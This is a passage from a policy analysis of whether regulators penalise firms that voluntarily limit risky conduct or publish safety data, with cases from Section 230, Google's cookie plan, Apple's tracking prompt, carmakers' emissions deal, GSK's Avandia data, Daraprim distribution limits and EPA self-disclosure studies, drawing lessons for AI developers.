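Congress overturned the result in 1996 with Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act. One of its stated aims was to remove disincentives to develop and use filtering technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes two main protections, which address opposite complaints.

Section 230(c)(1) covers material that a service leaves up. It bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Prodigy would have won under this provision regardless of its guidelines, software and staff.

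Under Section 230(c)(2), a service is not liable for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The provision also protects companies that give others tools to filter such material.

In terms of the earlier example, Congress made a libel claim equally likely to succeed whether or not a service moderates, but it didn't otherwise reward moderation. A service therefore gains from moderating whenever the trust this earns is worth more than the moderation costs.

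The courts soon read the first protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it bars lawsuits over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. The court applied the protection even though Zeran had told America Online about the false posts. Under *Cubby*, a service that knew about a libel and ignored it could have been liable as a distributor, but *Zeran* removed that liability.

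This is why critics later objected that Section 230 also shelters firms that do nothing. Judge Robert Katzmann wrote in 2019 that the law, as courts apply it, protects activities "undreamt of in 1996", and suggested that Congress reconsider its scope. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the text supports a much more modest immunity than courts have recognized. Some members of Congress have proposed changes to make services remove more content, and others have proposed changes to make them remove less. The main exceptions to the immunity cover federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some cases involving sex trafficking.

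The objection is strong, but it doesn't count against removing the penalty on moderation. Correcting *Stratton Oakmont* required only that moderation not leave a service worse off than CompuServe. Congress could have done this by protecting services that moderate while leaving them liable for libels they knew about. The European Union's rule on voluntary investigations by platforms is narrower in this way.

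### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

Prodigy's rules applied only on its own service. When a dominant company limits what other businesses can do, a competition authority has a better reason to intervene, even if the limit also protects the public.

Google's Chrome browser lets websites store small pieces of data called cookies on a user's device. A third-party cookie comes from a domain other than the one the user is visiting, often an advertising company's, and lets that company follow the user between sites. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and offer advertisers a set of replacement tools called the Privacy Sandbox.

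The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether this would abuse Google's probable dominance among web browsers. As the CMA (2025) later summarized them, it had three main concerns:

- Google would restrict other companies' ability to track users but keep its own.
- By moving advertising functions into Chrome, Google could favour its own advertising services in ways that nobody outside could check.
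- Chrome's users would have too little choice over how Google used their data for advertising.

The last of these is a demand for more privacy, and none of the others is an objection to it. A browser maker with no advertising business could have removed the same cookies without raising the first two.

The CMA also objected to how Google announced its plan. Google had said it would remove the cookies within two years, but other companies did not yet know what would replace them. The CMA thought these announcements were likely to be an abuse in themselves because they created uncertainty in the market. A regulator can therefore object when a dominant firm announces a restriction too early, although Google could have reduced the uncertainty by publishing more about its plan.

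In February 2022 the CMA accepted commitments from Google instead of pursuing the case further. Google promised to consult other companies, to involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in designing the tools, and not to discriminate against its advertising rivals. It could still remove the cookies, but it agreed to limit its own use of data once they were gone.

Google never carried out its plan to remove third-party cookies. In July 2024 it said it would instead ask users whether to keep them, and the CMA replied that its concerns remained. In April 2025 Google dropped that plan too, and two weeks later asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed the release, partly because they feared Google would change its mind again. The CMA released Google in October 2025 because Google no longer planned the conduct that had worried the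 CMA. That month Google retired several of the replacement tools, including one designed to hide users' internet addresses.

Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome had the least lasting effect of the restraints in these cases. Users can still block the cookies in Chrome's settings, but they remain available to advertisers. The privacy regulator was "far from enthused" when Google first decided to keep them, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month*.

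It is hard to say how much the CMA contributed to this outcome. Tests found that publishers would earn materially less with the replacement tools than with cookies, and fewer than 20% of sites had adopted one of the main tools. Google might have given up for those reasons alone. It also retreated after promising not to favour its own business, which fits the suspicion that it had wanted the plan partly for the competitive advantage.

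But the commitments did create a poor incentive. Google came under close supervision because it planned to limit tracking, and the supervision ended when it abandoned the plan. The CMA had good reasons for both decisions, but another dominant firm could still conclude that the easiest way to avoid such supervision is not to limit tracking.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple kept its limit on tracking but received two large fines over it. Since April 2021, Apple has required other companies' apps on iPhones and iPads to show a prompt called App Tracking Transparency before they can use a device's advertising identifier. The identifier lets advertisers recognize the same device across different companies' apps. French advertising and media associations complained before the launch. The French competition authority declined to suspend the prompt but continued to investigate.

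| Authority | Main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, March 2025 | Other publishers had to get users' consent twice, but Apple did not | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy, December 2025 | Asking twice restricted publishers more than privacy required | Fine of €98.6 million |
| Germany, August 2026 | The prompts steered users towards refusing other companies and accepting Apple | Binding commitments and no fine |

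Consent given through Apple's prompt did not satisfy privacy law, so publishers also had to show their own consent form. According to *Targeted advertising*, the French Autorité de la concurrence's account of its decision, users had to refuse tracking only once but had to accept it twice. Apple at first did not ask users of its own apps for consent, and later asked only once. The French privacy regulator fined Apple separately for initially not asking.

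The French authority accepted Apple's privacy aim. It consulted the privacy regulator, which advised that a few changes would let Apple's prompt collect legally valid consent without weakening users' protection. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) similarly found that Apple could have protected users just as well by letting developers ask for consent in a single step. An authority that condemns a safety or privacy measure as disproportionate should be able to name an alternative that protects people equally well, as both of these authorities could.

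Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, focused on the design of the prompts. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that Apple may protect users more than the law requires, but that its rules may not favor its own services over competitors'. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that Apple must remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from its prompt, let publishers use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and allow them to combine the two requests into one. Mundt added that the authority was not trying to get more people to consent.

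Accounts of the German case differ. *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), a statement by ZAW, an advertising association that brought the complaint, says that the authority found a breach of competition law. PPC Land reports that the case ended without such a finding and that Apple rejected the authority's preliminary view. PPC Land's account is more likely, since the authority settled the case by accepting commitments. The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* says that the changes apply in almost all of the EU, but PPC Land reports that they apply only to users in Germany.

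The prompt may have served Apple's own market position, since Apple does not show it for its own advertising. Apple argues that this advertising involves no tracking because it uses only data from Apple's products and does not combine data across companies. That is consistent with Apple's definition of tracking, but Apple chose the definition, and it has far more data of its own than a small publisher does. German privacy regulators, who have no such commercial interest, still regarded the prompt as good for privacy.

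Apple could also have gained if publishers had stopped relying on advertising and charged users instead, because it often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. But a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, cited by PPC Land, found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, compared with apps on Google's store.

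*Conflicting rules*, by the law firm Steptoe, takes a less favourable view of the cases and suggests that a dominant firm can face heavy sanctions under EU law for an "overzealous" approach to privacy. The fines did penalize Apple for limiting tracking, in the sense that it would have paid neither if it had left tracking alone. But Apple could have avoided the main objections by asking for consent once and holding its own apps to the same standard, without protecting users any less.

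Apple said it would appeal the Italian fine, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025), and its appeal in France was still undecided in April 2026. In September, Holt (2026) reported in *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules* that a new lawsuit also accuses Apple of holding other developers to stricter rules than it applies to itself.

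### The carmakers that sided with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing their cars' greenhouse gas emissions, while the Trump administration was preparing to freeze the federal standards at their 2020 level. Within six weeks the Justice Department had opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies. News of the investigation came on the same day federal officials told California the deal appeared to be illegal (Fortune, 2019).

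The U.S. Department of Justice suspected that four competitors had agreed with each other to limit what they sold, and its argument had some basis. In a letter to a senator, it pointed out that the companies had announced the deal in one document, with a single signature block and the words "we all agree" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020). An agreement between competitors to restrict output can be illegal even if its purpose is popular, and a state's involvement does not automatically excuse it.

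The timing looked worse, because President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter on August 21 and the department opened its investigation the next day. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations* (2024) reports that officials had first discussed the deal on July 30, and that by August 6 career lawyers had drafted a memo that found it potentially unlawful. On August 22 a senior official gave one of those lawyers less than two hours to turn the draft into the basis for an investigation. The lawyer stood by the legal analysis but thought the preparation had been "inappropriately abbreviated".

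Some staff assigned to the case objected and called it a "political hot potato". An official in the department's environment division also sent emails about countering the "machinations" of certain states and car companies. The inspector general found the emails troubling but found no evidence that they influenced the decision. The inspector general also concluded that too little evidence of improper political influence existed to justify a wider review, which is weaker than a finding that politics played no part. The official who sent the emails declined to be interviewed, and the inspector general cannot compel former employees to testify.

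The investigation was light. Officials met with each company, then sent each a formal demand with one question, whether the companies had made an agreement among themselves. All four said they had not and that each had dealt with California separately. The department closed the case in January 2020.

This supports the attention claim more than the treatment claim. The lawyers began with press reports, and the joint announcement was their main evidence. A carmaker that had quietly decided to build cleaner cars would have given them nothing to investigate. But the companies suffered little beyond legal fees and some bad publicity.

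The deal also served the companies' interests. It was stricter than the proposed federal standards but looser than California's existing ones. According to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*, the companies would cut emissions by 3.7% a year for five years instead of 4.7% a year for four. Both schedules reduce emissions by between 17% and 18%, but the new one gave the companies an extra year. They also received additional credits for electric cars and more certainty about what California would require.

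The carmakers kept their limits. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* shows that the original four and Volvo each signed a separate agreement with California in 2020. The five companies later defended California's authority in court. Stellantis joined them in 2024, and all six were still bound in August 2025, according to Reynolds (2025), in *Six Automakers Still Bound By California Emission Laws*, even though the federal government had by then removed California's power to set such rules. The investigation did not make these companies less cautious, though it may have taught them to avoid joint announcements.

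Truck makers gave up a similar agreement. In 2023 the four companies that control about 99% of the American heavy-truck market signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California. They promised to follow the state's emissions rules even if a court decided that California had no authority to impose them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, investigated. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) reports that the FTC closed the case after all four promised to disregard the agreement's restrictions and never to sign another like it.

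The FTC had a stronger competition argument than the Justice Department did in 2019, because the signatories made up almost the whole market and had agreed to limits on sales. It particularly objected that one manufacturer might try to enforce the limits against another. A single truck maker can still promise California cleaner engines if its agreement leaves out the terms the FTC condemned.

However, the FTC also made clear that it disliked the policy. Its statement praised the administration for blocking California's rules and described the companies' promises as protection against other states with "similar ESG aspirations", meaning environmental and social goals. The French and Italian authorities could explain how Apple might protect users equally well without harming competition, but the FTC offered no alternative that would keep trucks equally clean. It seems to have regarded the end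 of the emissions limits as part of its success.

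## Did drug makers that published data or limited distribution fare worse?

In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began putting its trial results online, and three years later outside researchers used them to link its diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks. GSK's experience helps test whether authorities penalize firms for publishing safety data. In 2015 Vyera Pharmaceuticals restricted who could buy its drug Daraprim, and a federal court later found that it had done so to keep out competitors. An authority had good reason to distrust that restriction.

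### GSK's trial register

GSK's openness was only partly voluntary. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for fraud, accusing it of withholding trials in which its antidepressant Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and adolescents and sometimes seemed more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. That month GSK announced a public register of trials of all its marketed drugs, according to CBS News. In August it settled, paying $2.5 million and accepting a legal duty to run the register. Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*, called it the industry's first comprehensive register.

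The settlement required GSK to publish summaries of every trial since December 27, 2000. The first batch covered 65 trials of Avandia and took 30 employees a month to assemble, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. The requirement lasted ten years, but GSK said it would make the register permanent (Kondro, 2004, *New standard of disclosure set*). GSK's chief medical officer, Ronald Krall, later said the company had known that publication could have many consequences, "some of which could be trouble".

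Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, called GSK's trial register a "treasure trove", according to KevinMD (2007), a medical blog quoting The New York Times. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, used the register for a meta-analysis of rosiglitazone, the active ingredient in Avandia. A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials to look for effects that each trial is too small to detect. Nissen and Wolski screened 116 trials and used 42. They found 35 of the 42 through the register, and 26 of those 35 had never appeared in a journal.

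Simply adding up the patients across the 42 trials would have been misleading. In total, 86 of 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks (0.55%), compared with 72 of 12,283 in the control groups (0.59%), which makes the drug look slightly safer. But the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients, so these totals mix the drug's effect with differences between the trials. Five early trials put 1,967 people on rosiglitazone and only 793 in control groups, while a later one put 1,456 on the drug and 2,895 on other treatments.

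Nissen and Wolski instead compared the two groups within each trial and then combined the comparisons. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The data were therefore compatible with anything from almost no increase to a near doubling. They acknowledged that most of the trials were not designed to study heart disease, and that reclassifying a few events could change the result. They also had only summary data, and they urged GSK to release its data on individual patients.

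### The restrictions on Avandia

In June 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would strengthen the heart warnings on both rosiglitazone (Avandia) and its main rival, pioglitazone, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2007). An FDA advisory board voted 22–1 that year to keep Avandia available.

The FDA went much further in September 2010. New patients could take rosiglitazone only if other medicines had failed to control their blood sugar and they did not want pioglitazone. Doctors and patients had to enrol in a special programme, and from November 2011 patients could get it only by mail from certified pharmacies. European regulators took the drug off the market.

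Most of the commercial damage in the United States came before these rules took effect. The number of American patients filling prescriptions fell from 235,500 in January 2010 to about 119,000 in October, according to the FDA (2011). Bad publicity probably explains most of that drop.

The main evidence in Avandia's favour came from RECORD, a trial that GSK began in 2001 because European regulators required it. The trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and was large enough to test for a broad measure of heart trouble, but not for heart attacks alone. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives its final results. *Rosiglitazone: can meta-analysis accurately estimate excess cardiovascular risk* recalculates the 2007 estimate with RECORD's interim results added.

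| Analysis | Outcome | Relative risk measure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski | Heart attack | 1.43 | 1.03–1.98 |
| The same, with interim RECORD results | Heart attack | 1.35 | 1.04–1.75 |
| RECORD, final results | Heart attack | 1.14 | 0.80–1.63 |
| RECORD, final results | Hospitalization or death from heart disease | 0.99 | 0.85–1.16 |

The FDA asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to check RECORD independently, and Duke confirmed the original findings. In November 2013 the agency announced it would lift the main restrictions. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation centre, said "our level of concern is considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The FDA (2015) ended the rest of the programme two years later.

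The heart attack risk suggested by the data in GSK's register may have been real. RECORD's confidence interval for heart attacks includes 1.43, so the trial does not rule out the increase that Nissen and Wolski estimated. Meta-analyses by GSK and the FDA had also supported their findings. In 2020, according to the BMJ, researchers at Yale analyzed individual patient data from 33 GSK trials and found a 33% higher risk of a combined outcome that included heart attack, heart failure and death. Part of that increase may reflect heart failure, which doctors already knew the drug could cause. The FDA restricted Avandia on a worrying but uncertain signal and relaxed the restrictions when better evidence arrived, which is roughly what a drug regulator should do.

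### Did quieter companies escape?

The obvious comparison is with Takeda, which sold pioglitazone, a drug in the same class as GSK's. The FDA's 2010 rule steered patients towards Takeda's drug. But pioglitazone had already been tested in a large randomized trial of heart outcomes. The trial's main measure showed no significant benefit, but patients on the drug had fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths taken together. Takeda therefore had better evidence than GSK, which gave the FDA a reason to prefer pioglitazone that was unrelated to which company published more.

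Companies that kept their results private probably escaped outside scrutiny. An academic could not have repeated the Avandia analysis on a company with no trial register. Several companies had promised to publish more after the Paxil affair, but The New York Times' *Despite Vow, Drug Makers Still Withhold Data* reported that many results were still missing. It also noted criticism of Merck and Pfizer for being slow to disclose signs that painkillers such as Vioxx might harm the heart. Nissen and Wolski complained that companies had applied to test more than 50 new drugs in Avandia's class but rarely published safety findings for the ones that failed.

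This supports the claim that openness attracts attention, although two researchers took notice before officials did. Avandia might have come under suspicion anyway, because the World Health Organization had insisted that GSK carry out its own meta-analysis in 2005, according to *Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris*. The register probably exposed the problem sooner, and it allowed people outside GSK and the FDA to find it.

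Much less evidence supports the claim that officials treated GSK more harshly because it was open. The authorities penalized it mainly for withholding information. GSK paid New York to settle claims that it had hidden the Paxil trials. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to leaving Avandia safety data out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, including data from two heart-safety studies that European regulators had prompted. The fine was about $243 million. GSK also paid $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misrepresented Avandia's safety, with no finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

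GSK seems to have earned little credit for its register. In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*, GSK cited the results on its website as proof of its transparency after Senate investigators accused it of playing down the drug's risks. A few months later, the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus, Grassley Find Company Failed to Promptly Alert FDA about Drug Risks* (2010) still accused the company of failing to publish studies promptly. The senators had a point, since a company can post summaries for the public and still leave required data out of its reports to the regulator.

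GSK kept disclosing data afterwards. The settlement required this until 2014, which ruled out the silence that Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts for firms with good reputations. But GSK later gave the Yale researchers far more detailed data than the settlement had required, and they used it to criticize Avandia again.

### How safety limits can block generic drugs

The FDA's programme for Avandia was a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which the agency can require when a drug carries serious risks. The strictest programmes control who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Companies may also restrict distribution voluntarily, usually because a drug is hard to store, needs skilled staff to inject it or requires close monitoring.

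Either kind of limit can also keep out competitors. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that its version works in the body the same way as the brand-name drug, and it needs samples of the brand-name drug to test this. Generic companies usually buy samples from wholesalers or specialty pharmacies, but a brand-name company that controls every sale can refuse to sell to them.

The first generic version typically costs 30% to 40% less than the brand-name drug and takes 60% to 70% of its sales. A company selling $100 million of a drug each year could protect at least $60 million in annual sales by keeping that competitor out. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* gives an estimate that such tactics cost the country $5.4 billion a year.

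In the best-known dispute over a genuinely dangerous drug, the generic company Mylan sued Celgene in 2014. Celgene sold thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, and a related cancer drug, Revlimid. Mylan alleged that Celgene was using its safety programme as an excuse to withhold samples, even after the FDA had accepted Mylan's own precautions. Celgene replied that it had no duty to supply a competitor, and that it could be blamed if someone came to harm during Mylan's tests. They settled in 2019 without a trial.

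Celgene's restrictions could have been both necessary and useful against competitors. Thalidomide could hardly have returned to the market without strict controls. Defenders of REMS argue more generally that the FDA limits distribution only for drugs that would otherwise be too dangerous to approve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017). But the need to keep thalidomide away from pregnant women does not necessarily justify withholding it from a laboratory that follows the same precautions.

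### Daraprim

Daraprim is the best treatment for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems or leave them with brain damage within a day of the first symptoms. The drug had been on sale since 1953, and it had no patent protection and no safety problem that called for restricted distribution. Vyera, which Martin Shkreli had founded, bought the American rights in 2015 and raised the price from $17.60 to $750 a tablet.

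Before Vyera had finished buying Daraprim, Shkreli told the company to move the drug into closed distribution. Contracts with distributors banned sales to generic companies and limited how much anyone else could buy. He told an investor that closed distribution would prevent generic competition, and that even three years without competition would be "a great payout". When Vyera learned that a middleman planned to resell five bottles to a generic company, its chief executive bought the bottles back the next day for $750,000.

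The FTC and seven states sued. Vyera settled shortly before the case went to a seven-day trial. In January 2022, Judge Denise Cote ruled that Shkreli had broken antitrust law and that his justifications for the restrictions were "pretextual". *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023) sets out her findings, which Shkreli did not contest on appeal. The lack of samples and ingredients delayed one generic company by 30 months and another by about two years. Judge Cote banned Shkreli from the drug industry for life and ordered him to repay up to $64.6 million in profits. An appeals court upheld both orders, according to the FTC.

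Vyera would have passed a crude test of sincerity, because it kept to a limit that reduced its sales. Sales of Daraprim fell sharply, partly because the drug had become hard to obtain, and hospitals reported that they couldn't get it. Vyera could accept lower sales because its gross profit margin had reached 98%. Its motive is clear from its other contracts. Under one, which could not have protected patients, it paid an ingredient supplier almost $9.5 million to keep generic companies from buying the ingredient, and never received any of the ingredient itself.

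The authorities penalized Vyera for suppressing competition, which it did partly by restricting distribution. Other companies use closed distribution for drugs that need careful handling, and the FTC treats this as normal in its brief. But after seeing one company lie about its reasons for a restriction, an authority may suspect a developer like Alder on less evidence.

### The CREATES Act

In December 2019, Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets a generic company sue a brand-name company that refuses to sell it samples. If the generic company wins, the court orders the sale, makes the brand-name company pay the legal costs and may add a financial penalty, according to FDA's *Access to Product Samples*. One of the law's three defences covers a company that was neither making nor selling the drug when the request arrived and had no access to stock, according to Covington's *CREATES Act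 Becomes Law* (2020).

For drugs with the strictest safety programmes, the generic company must first get an authorization from the FDA. This means the FDA now decides whether the company can handle the drug safely, instead of a competitor that would lose money by saying yes. The safety programme still applies to doctors, pharmacies and patients.

Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorizations and denied only two requests. This suggests that generic companies could usually handle dangerous drugs safely enough, although companies with weak safety plans may never have applied. The threat of a lawsuit under the act also seems to get brand companies to supply samples. In the first such lawsuit, Teva sought samples of a drug for Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder, from Amicus Therapeutics and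 dropped the case once Amicus agreed to supply them.

The act corrects the abuse without penalizing companies for limiting distribution to protect patients. Celgene could keep every control on thalidomide that protected patients and would lose only the power to decide which competitors could test the drug.

### Adding a warning

Drug law also deals with the problem, identified by Arlen and Kraakman, that a company's precautions can become evidence against it. The FDA normally has to approve changes to a drug's label, but when new evidence of a risk emerges, a brand-name company can add or strengthen a warning as soon as it notifies the agency. The FDA may still reject the change later.

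Because brand-name companies can strengthen their warnings without waiting for the FDA, they have more trouble defending a weak one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician sued Wyeth after a clinic injected her with one of its drugs and she lost part of her arm. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its label. The Supreme Court let her claim stand because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have refused. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the court protected generic companies from similar claims because they must copy the brand-name label and can't add warnings. Brand-name companies are therefore exposed to more lawsuits than generic ones, but they can reduce that exposure by strengthening their warnings.

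A company might still fear that a new warning would look like an admission that the old label was inadequate. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this risk. If a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. If GSK had strengthened Avandia's label in 2006, a patient who had a heart attack in 2005 could not have cited the new label to prove that the old one was inadequate.

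A court may still admit the later measure for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was. The rule governs evidence in federal court, so it doesn't stop a regulator from opening an investigation after reading a new warning.

Rule 407's main limitation for a cautious developer is that it protects only measures taken after a harm. If Alder bans face identification after a stalker uses its model to find someone, the victim can't use the ban to prove Alder's negligence. But if Alder had already written the ban before the stalker struck, the rule would not apply, and the victim could use the ban against it.

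### Why drug makers are an imperfect guide to AI

Every company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first give the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and must keep reporting safety data afterwards. The agency therefore has information about secretive companies as well as open ones. Muraglitazar, an experimental diabetes drug related to Avandia, never reached the market after an analysis of its trials revealed heart risks. Its developer would have faced the FDA's review even if it had said less in public.

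American law has no similar requirement for AI models, so an AI developer that publishes dangerous test results may be giving officials information they have about no other developer. A cautious drug company stands out much less, so GSK's experience doesn't show that an AI developer can publish safety data without attracting extra attention from officials. Firms that look harder for their own failures can also appear worse in enforcement statistics, as some hospitals do.

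GSK's register made a difference even with compulsory reporting. The FDA could see more of the Avandia data than Nissen and Wolski could, but their article turned the drug's risks into a public controversy. According to AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*, the affair led to new FDA guidance that changed how the agency evaluates diabetes drugs. Later drug makers therefore had to address heart safety whether or not they ran a public register.

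## Do enforcement records show that firms which report themselves are treated worse?

In three studies of American environmental enforcement, regulators inspected plants less often after the owners promised to cut pollution or reported their own violations. Among hospitals, by contrast, those that looked hardest for blood clots recorded the most, and a federal programme that cut payments to hospitals with poor safety scores penalized the best-equipped ones most often. The difference seems to depend on whether the authority rewards reporting or only counts the harm that is found.

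Enforcement records have an advantage over the disputes involving Anthropic, Google or GSK because they include firms that officials left alone. The environmental records cover two kinds of conduct. One is a promise to do more than the law requires, which resembles Alder's ban. The other is *self-disclosure*, in which a firm voluntarily reports its own violation or failure to an authority. Like published safety data, this admission of fault gives officials evidence they might never have found, though it doesn't limit what the firm does.

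### A promise to pollute less

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The programme, called 33/50, was voluntary and its targets were unenforceable, but each company that joined had to file a plan, and more than 82% of the plans named specific reductions. By 1995 the agency had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had accepted.

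The EPA had said that joining would not affect enforcement. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested this with data from 1989 to 1995 on 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 plants. They counted inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The table gives the average share of plants that had at least one in a year, before any adjustment.

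| | Firms that joined | Firms that did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, 1989–91 | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| Inspection, 1992–95 | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Enforcement action, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

Official attention seems to have led firms to make the promise, rather than the other way round. Regulators visited participants slightly more often than other firms in 1992–95, but the gap had been wider before the programme existed. Participants were also much larger, with about 34,000 employees on average against 5,000. About 42% of them had faced an enforcement action in 1989–90, compared with 10% of the others. Innes and Sam estimate that a recent enforcement action made a firm about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

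Innes and Sam then adjusted for differences such as size, industry, emissions and each plant's enforcement history. They estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by 37%, the chance of any inspection that year by 26%, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Enforcement actions range from notices of violation to criminal charges, and many do not start with an inspection, so the last figure reflects both attention and treatment.

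These estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. The average number of inspections per plant rose by the same amount in both groups, and the advantage for participants appears only after the researchers account for other differences. Innes and Sam think regulators in the 1990s were inspecting large firms more, which would have hidden any reward for joining. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on how well they measured firm size. They also tested whether some unmeasured trait had led firms both to join and to attract fewer inspections, and found no sign of one, though such tests can miss a modest bias. The effect on enforcement varied from year to year and was statistically clear only in 1992 and 1995.

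Regulators may have had good reason to inspect participants less. Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut participants' toxic releases by over 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in its first year, though an earlier study they cite, by Vidovic and Khanna, attributed the apparent improvement to a general decline in pollution. But lower emissions explain little of the reduction in inspections. The 37% reduction is estimated with emissions held constant, and the fall in pollution reduced inspections by only about a further 6%, so regulators apparently rewarded firms for joining as well as for polluting less.

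### How the Audit Policy works

In December 1995 the EPA introduced a more explicit reward, known as the Audit Policy, for companies that report their own violations. EPA guidance divides a civil penalty into two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that recovers what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets the policy's nine conditions doesn't pay the gravity part but still owes what it saved. Otherwise it could break a rule deliberately, report itself and keep the savings.

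Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists the conditions. The company must find the violation through an audit or a similar systematic check, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must report the violation within 21 days and before officials announce an inspection or someone gives notice of a lawsuit. It then has to repair the harm, normally within 60 days, take steps to prevent recurrence, and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of an existing order or settlement, and violations that caused serious harm or an imminent danger.

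A company that meets every condition except the systematic check still gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty. EPA (2000) also states that it will generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that reports in good faith and acts to prevent a recurrence.

Suppose a factory saves $20,000 by skipping some tests, and the gravity part of the penalty is $80,000. If an inspector discovers the violation, the factory owes $100,000. If the factory finds the violation in an audit and reports it, the factory owes $20,000. If an employee notices the violation by chance and the factory reports it, the factory owes $40,000.

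The policy's rules therefore determine much of how a company is treated for the violation it reports. They don't determine whether reporting brings more inspectors, who might find other violations. When a commenter on an early version asked the agency to consider audits in its enforcement, the agency replied that a promise to forgo inspections would be "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". It added that companies with effective audits should perform better, and that inspectors would probably consider this.

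EPA staff disagreed about whether a self-report should make them more suspicious of a company. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) quotes a former EPA attorney who said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". One inspector said they would make her less suspicious of a company, while another said they would make him more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes elsewhere. If most inspectors had thought as he did, reporting would have led to more inspections.

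### What happened to the companies that reported

Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities that came under federal hazardous-waste rules. In 2001, 325 of them disclosed a violation, or about one in 2,000. Stafford estimated that disclosing reduced a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002 by four-fifths on average, and from 1.87% to 0.04% for a typical facility.

Companies don't report themselves at random, so Stafford needed to separate the effect of reporting from the effect of being the kind of facility that reports. Some states had passed laws that protected companies from civil penalties for violations they disclosed. Such laws encourage disclosure but give inspectors no obvious reason to visit a facility more or less often, so Stafford used this difference between states to estimate the effect of reporting. Disclosing facilities also had unmeasured traits that made inspections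 more likely, so a simpler comparison would have made reporting look worse for a company than it was.

The direction of Stafford's result is more believable than its size. Even without disclosure, regulators would have inspected only about six of the 325 facilities in a year if those facilities had been typical. They were more likely than average to be large, so the expected number was higher, but disclosure still had few inspections to prevent. Stafford repeated the analysis on about 35,000 large producers of hazardous waste. The estimated effect was similar but only marginally significant, and the state laws no longer clearly predicted which facilities disclosed. Without that link, the method is much less able to separate the effect of disclosure from selection.

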